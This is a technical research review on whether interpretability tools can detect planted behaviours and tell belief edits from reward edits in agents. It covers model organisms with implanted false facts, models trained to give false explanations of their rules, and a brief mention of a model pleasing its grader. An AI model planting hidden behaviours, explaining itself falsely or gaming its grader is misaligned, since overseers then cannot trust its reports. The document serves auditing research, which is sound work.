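The network was much worse at inferring beliefs. It had to predict whether the pedestrian thought each of 24 places was open, and it was right 76% of the time. No pedestrian thought more than five places were closed, so answering "open" every time would have scored at least 79%, though that strategy would never detect a false belief, and the network detected some. All the pedestrians also came from one simulator, which chooses each destination based on a desire and a belief. The researchers accept that without this structure, the mental states they try to recover would not be well defined. An end-to-end policy may well lack this structure.

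In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on rewards drawn without favouring sparsity, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier made few errors, but its labels recorded only how each policy was made, so Xu and Rivera had to check separately whether it was detecting goal-directed behaviour. Site labels have the same weakness, because they record only which component was edited.

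### Equal behaviour, unequal readings

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to show a known odd behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Model Organism Lottery* whether a tool that works on one model organism also works on another with the same behaviour. They trained models to show three behaviours: accepting eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. The first resembles a changed belief and the second a changed preference, but the tools only had to identify the behaviour.

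The 61 models came from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Six of the seven training methods started from finished models. The researchers trained these on sample conversations, on invented documents that presented the behaviour as fact, or on pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated text mixed in. For the seventh, they altered some of the data from the preference stage of OLMo's original training and reran that stage, so that the model learned the behaviour along with everything else the stage taught.

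A tool might do better on one model only because that model's planted behaviour is stronger. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the rate for the model from the seventh method. *AuditBench* (2026), another suite of models with planted behaviours, also varies the training but does not control for strength in this way.

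Szablewski and colleagues then used four tools on the models. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens translates activations into words, and the Jacobian lens does the same with a correction for differences between layers. For the fourth, the researchers steered each model along the difference between its activations and the original model's, then had another language model guess the behaviour from the resulting text.

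The scores still varied widely. The training method that gave the most readable models for one behaviour often did not for another, and changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking of methods again. Mixing in unrelated text lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. Generating the submarine data differently made the behaviour harder to find at the same strength. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, but the researchers tested this only on the baking facts, which the tools already read poorly.

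Two models can show a behaviour equally often on a set of prompts and still differ in most of what training changed inside them. The clearest sign of this came from 96 further models that the researchers made by distillation. Each of these "student" models started as a clean copy of the other base model and was trained on conversations written by its "teacher" model. The table gives the oracle's average accuracy.

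| How the model got the behaviour | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training during the original preference stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

The students were trained on conversations, as were some of the directly trained models, so the type of training can't by itself explain why the students were harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the material for direct training is stylistically odd and leaves detectable traces, while a student is exposed to the behaviour only through its teacher's ordinary answers. They did not test this explanation, and for most of the students they ran only the oracle.

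If the explanation is right, the oracle was partly detecting how the researchers had planted the behaviour. An edit classifier could also learn the traces of one editing method. But the tools generally did better when they could compare a model with its original version, and an edit classifier can always be given that comparison because an experimenter can run the network again without the edit.

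Models matched on the strength of a behaviour can also differ in how much general damage they have. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that gave the false baking facts about 71% of the time, one of which answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* suite, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so its score depended on something other than the planted behaviour. This seems to conflict with the idea that unnatural training makes a behaviour easy to find, but both effects could exist, and 19 models aren't enough to separate them.

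### What a planted rule settles

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted rules instead of habits. Each of their 720 models answers yes or no to a case described by ten named fields, such as whether to buy a car given its colour and horsepower. The answer should follow a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the language model Gemma-2-2B for each tree and kept only models that followed it in more than 95% of cases.

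A third of the models also learned to explain their answers correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation that named other fields, and a third learned no explanations. To test a tool, the researchers gave a language model ten of the answers and the tool's output, and had it guess the rule. A second language model then applied the guess to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the second model predicted the answer correctly.

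| Extra information | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracer | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to the answer, helped in every column. The other two internal tools rarely beat the ten answers alone. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it for an explanation worked best. Even relevance patching added little accuracy on the largest trees, where every method scored between 57% and 61%, although it was still much better at identifying the right fields.

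Because Zhong and colleagues knew each rule, they could also check what the tools' scores depended on. In 80 of the car-buying models, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 2% of the variation in the logit lens's. The identity of the field accounted for 3% of the variation for relevance patching and 47% for the logit lens. The logit lens's scores mostly reflected the contents of the question. A measurement in the maze could go wrong in the same way, by responding to the presence of cheese regardless of what the agent was going to do about it.

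They also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W ∣ D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's answer to a new case X, D is the set of answers already seen, V is the model's explanation, and W is the tool's output. I measures how much information W adds about Y for someone who already has X, D and V. If I is zero, the tool can't help. An edit classifier therefore needs to be compared with one that uses only behaviour. If both do equally well, the internal measurements have contributed nothing.

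The planted tree shows which fields the answer depends on, but not how the network computes the answer, and Zhong and colleagues say they don't claim that the models contain explicit trees. Labeling an edit as a belief edit or a reward edit requires understanding that computation, because the label depends on what an internal signal does.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, come closer to testing that. Half of the benchmark asks methods to find the connections in a network that carry out a task. For one model the researchers knew the answer, because they had trained it to use particular connections to work out who receives something in a sentence. The score there is the chance that a method ranks a real connection above an irrelevant one. Four ordinary language models have no answer key, so the score is how far the selected connections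 fall short of reproducing the full model's behaviour, with 0 as the best result. On the same kind of sentence, three of the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Known connections (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Testing each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate (EAP-IG-activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

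Testing each connection exactly did worse than chance on the model with known connections but best on GPT-2, so anyone choosing methods by their results on the known model would have rejected it. The gradient estimate did well on all three, so success can carry over, but one known model was not enough to predict which methods would succeed elsewhere. Part of the mismatch may come from the different scores. Mueller and colleagues also used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow, and they point out that removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many.

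The other half of the benchmark starts with a guess about a quantity the network computes. For two-digit addition, the guess is that the network stores whether to carry a one. The researchers run it on 17 + 25, replace the supposed carry signal with the one from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and check whether the answer changes from 42 to 32. Llama-3.1 8B gets 96% of such sums right, but the best method, applied at the best place in the network, produced the expected answer only 65% of the time. For Gemma-2 2B, the results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues say that these models may have no carry signal, or may store it in a form the methods can't find. The same two explanations would be possible if nobody could find separate signals for belief and reward in an end-to-end policy.

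### Would a policy need the same roles?

There is a good argument that many policies need separate world-model and reward components. *EVOKE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, separates an action's consequence, T(s, a), which is the same for every goal, from the usefulness of that consequence, which depends on the goal g. The worth of an action is then u_g(T(s, a)). An agent trained on one goal can memorise what to do in each situation. This fails when the same situation calls for different actions under different goals, and the most direct solution is then to relate what each action does to what the current goal requires.

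The argument gets stronger as the number of goals grows. With 1,000 mazes and 10 goals, a network that memorised the right behaviour for every combination would need 10,000 entries, while one that represented mazes and goals separately and combined them by a general rule would need 1,010. Training doesn't always find the smaller solution, but limiting the network's size favours it.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) adds a theorem that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy alone is enough to work out how its environment behaves. The theorem doesn't identify where in the network that knowledge is, and the researchers say they did not aim to recover the model that the agent itself uses to choose actions, which is the one an activation edit has to reach. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), such results require the observer to know the agent's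 goal, as P-learning does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats both the agent's world model and the rewards in it as only partly determined by behaviour.

Some networks learn to represent goals without being given labels for them. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to continue recordings of agents pursuing a series of unlabelled subgoals. A linear probe could identify the current subgoal about half the time from the middle layers, compared with 30% of the time from earlier layers.

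A network may not use what a probe can read from it, as *Represented but Not Used* (2026) argues for value estimates in language-model agents. The paper compares steering along a probe's direction with steering along the activation changes that occur naturally when a value changes. In a grid task, marking a cell as blocked or free produces those changes. The value changes there only because a fact about the grid changes, so an edit that copies the activation change could just as well be a belief edit.

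Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), by contrast, argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that systems can be directed towards the same thing, such as cheese, in radically different ways, so a probe trained on some of them may fail on others. They also doubt that having a goal is an objective property of a system that a probe could find. On their view, measures of goal-directedness show how well a chosen model of agents fits the system.

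Researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, but a classifier given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned. This is a reason not to feed raw weights or activations from different networks to one classifier, because separately trained networks needn't use the same unit for the same job. It is weak evidence that networks trained on the same task have nothing in common, since testing each network on examples of both tasks would show which one it had learned.

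The philosophical part of the argument is harder to answer, because if the maze network has only one signal for "the cheese is here" and "go here", then "belief edit" and "reward edit" describe the same change, and no data could show which description is correct. But that network had a single goal, and under the argument for shared roles, such a network should show little separation. The two sides therefore disagree more about policies with many goals, which experimenters could test by training otherwise identical end-to-end policies on one, two and ten goals. If shared tasks force shared roles, a classifier built on modular agents should do better as the number of goals rises.

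### A transfer test

The test below is this report's own proposal, and nobody has run it. The first step is to find measurements that exist in both kinds of agent. Decoded scenes and reward heads won't work because end-to-end policies lack them, and value estimates won't work because PlaNet has none. Every agent chooses actions, so the experimenter can measure those by putting all the agents in the same carefully chosen situations.

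In the corridor, this can be done with only a few situations. Suppose every agent has also learned to name the cell that contains the cheese when signaled, for a small separate reward. The experimenter keeps each edit in place and records the agent's first move from cell 3 in the ordinary corridor and in a mirrored one, where the cheese is in cell 1 and the cup is in cell 5. A third corridor has cheese at both ends, and the agent starts in cell 4.

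| Edit | Ordinary corridor | Cell it names there | Mirrored corridor | Cheese at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | 5 | left | right |
| Object swap | left | 1 | right | right |
| Reward swap | left | 5 | right | no preference |
| Move swap | left | 5 | right | left |
| Push towards "left" in the actor | left | 5 | left | left |

The four edits look the same in the ordinary corridor, but each produces a different pattern across the row. With two cheeses, for example, the reward swap leaves nothing worth reaching, while the move swap sends the agent away from the nearer cheese.

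Real edits would produce partial and noisy versions of these patterns, so the experimenter would need a classifier instead of a lookup table. Naming the cell also gives the network a second use for the cheese's position, so results might be better for agents trained this way than for agents like the maze network. Those agents don't name the cell, so experimenters would have to use a probe instead and fit it separately for each agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* collected new data and trained new probes even for each stage of a single agent's training, and the probes for the finished agent used 3,000 episodes.

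The experimenter also has to know the correct labels in the agents used for scoring. These agents could go from nearly modular to fully end-to-end:

| Agent in the test set | Source of the correct label |
|---|---|
| Modular architecture left out of training | its decoded scene, one-step predictions and reward head |
| End-to-end network trained to keep the cheese's position and the wanted object in chosen units | the training, checked by swapping the contents of those units |
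| End-to-end policy with a signal for which object pays | activations copied from a run in which only the scene, or only the signal, was different |
| End-to-end student of a modular agent | new measurements on the student |
| Ordinary end-to-end policy | none |

The policy with a signal is probably the most useful, because it is easy to train and nobody has to design its internals. But the agent observes the signal, so copying it arguably changes a belief about the signal. The label "reward edit" makes sense only if the signal counts as setting the goal rather than as another fact about the scene. For the ordinary policy in the last row, the experimenter can only check predictions. If the classifier labels a change a "belief edit", the agent should act as if it held the corresponding false belief in a situation the classifier has not seen.

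All the agents should do the same tasks and do them well. Belief edits and reward edits should change the agent's choice equally often, last equally long, and do equal harm on unrelated tasks. Otherwise the classifier could learn to label strong edits as belief edits. The experimenter should also make the edits in several ways, given what happened in the *Lottery*.

The experimenter should score the classifier on whole architectures left out of its training. A random tenth of the edits would come from agents the classifier already knows, and the fitted editors for world models did worse on new data even when the agent stayed the same. The number of architectures tested therefore matters more than the number of edits, because even ten thousand edits to one new agent are weak evidence of how well the classifier will do on another.

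The test should include random edits of the same size as controls. Those that only disturb the choice of action should be classified as "neither", so if many are classified as "belief edit", the classifier is detecting disturbance. Edits aimed at the wrong target check for the opposite error, which is missing a real edit because the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Moving a lamp that doesn't affect reward is still a belief edit, and making an absent object valuable is still a reward edit, though neither changes the route. A classifier that uses only behaviour will miss some of these edits, and internal measurements could help detect them.

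*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) sets conditions for planting a belief in a language model. The change should leave other beliefs alone, and the model should act on the new belief as well as recall it. These conditions would also suit the edits discussed here. The researchers also plant contrasting beliefs, because the response to a single belief can have two explanations. A model that starts writing code in the style its grader likes may want to please the grader, or may have inferred that the user likes that style too.

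### Students of modular agents

An end-to-end student of a modular teacher looks like an ideal halfway case. The experimenter collects observations x from many mazes and trains a plain network to match the teacher's choices by minimising

average over x of KL[π_teacher(a ∣ x) ‖ π_student(a ∣ x)]

The student then behaves like an agent whose parts are known. But the training matches only the two agents' choices, so the teacher's labels for edits may not apply to the student. If the teacher always goes to the cheese, the student can learn "walk towards the cheese" without ever representing how much the cheese is worth. In that case, no edit to the student corresponds to swapping the teacher's reward.

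Training the student on the edited teacher as well may not help. Suppose one signal marks runs with the object swap and another marks runs with the reward swap. In the ordinary corridor, the teacher makes the same moves after either swap, so the student gets identical targets and can treat the two signals as one. The student needs to distinguish them only if training includes situations where the swaps lead to different choices, such as the corridor with two cheeses.

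A language model distilled from another can differ from it internally, even on the same task. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2, on continuing a sequence of numbers. They removed components one at a time and identified those whose removal reduced the model's preference for the right answer by at least 20%. The student depended more heavily on fewer components and combined several of the teacher's functions in one place. It had no counterpart for one teacher component, which picks out related items earlier in the sequence. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) studied the same pair and found that some of the teacher's late-layer mechanisms had moved to the student's upper layers, while others had not survived.

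The student in that case had half as many layers as its teacher, so some reorganisation was unavoidable. A student as large as its teacher might keep more of the teacher's structure. But Haskins and Adams saw similar changes in two other pairs of models, and a student of Dreamer or PlaNet would also lose the division into world-model and reward components.

A student that learns only from recordings sees only what followed the actions its teacher chose. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) points out that predicting from such data does not automatically mean knowing what an action would cause. The student may have no expectations about actions the teacher rejected, so a belief edit would have none to change.

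The experimenter should therefore label each edit to the student from scratch, using the row of corridor tests. Comparing these labels with those of the corresponding edits in the teacher would show how often a role survives when the student copies only the teacher's behaviour. A second group of students could learn to match the teacher's internal signals too. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) does this with language models. Its students did better than students that had learned from outputs alone, and their mechanisms were more like their teachers'. If the classifier works on the second group but fails on the first, the difference in mechanism is the likely reason.

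### When half the "reward edit" verdicts are wrong

Even a classifier that passes the test could mislead people who use it. The figures in this calculation are illustrative and chosen for this report. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, so it recognises 90 of every 100 reward edits, and a specificity of 90%, so it wrongly calls 10 of every 100 other edits reward edits. Suppose too that 10% of the edits people make are reward edits. For 1,000 edits, the results are:

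| | Verdict "reward edit" | Any other verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward edits | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other edits | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Of the 180 "reward edit" verdicts, 90 are wrong, which is half. In general, if p is the share of reward edits, the proportion of these verdicts that are right is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

In a test set with equal numbers of reward edits and other edits, 90% of the same classifier's "reward edit" verdicts would be correct. An experimenter who saw that figure on a balanced dataset built from modular agents could easily expect it to hold elsewhere. If sensitivity and specificity both fell to 80% on end-to-end policies, 69% of the "reward edit" verdicts would be wrong at p = 10%.

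Nobody knows the real value of p, but it could be low, since the edits to the maze network all imitated changes in what the mouse sees. The classifier's other verdicts are much more reliable in this example, because only 10 of the 820 edits that it did not call reward edits were in fact reward edits. The classifier could therefore be useful for ruling out reward edits before it was good at identifying them.

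Raising specificity helps most. At 99% specificity, with sensitivity still at 90%, about 91% of the "reward edit" verdicts would be right. Requiring a second classifier with the same error rates to agree would do nearly as well, leaving 81 correct verdicts and 9 wrong ones, but only if the two classifiers erred independently. That is unlikely for classifiers trained on the same modular agents. To show with 95% confidence that specificity is above 99%, an experimenter would need to test about 300 non-reward edits and get no false alarms. If all 300 edits were made to one agent, the result would hold only for that agent.
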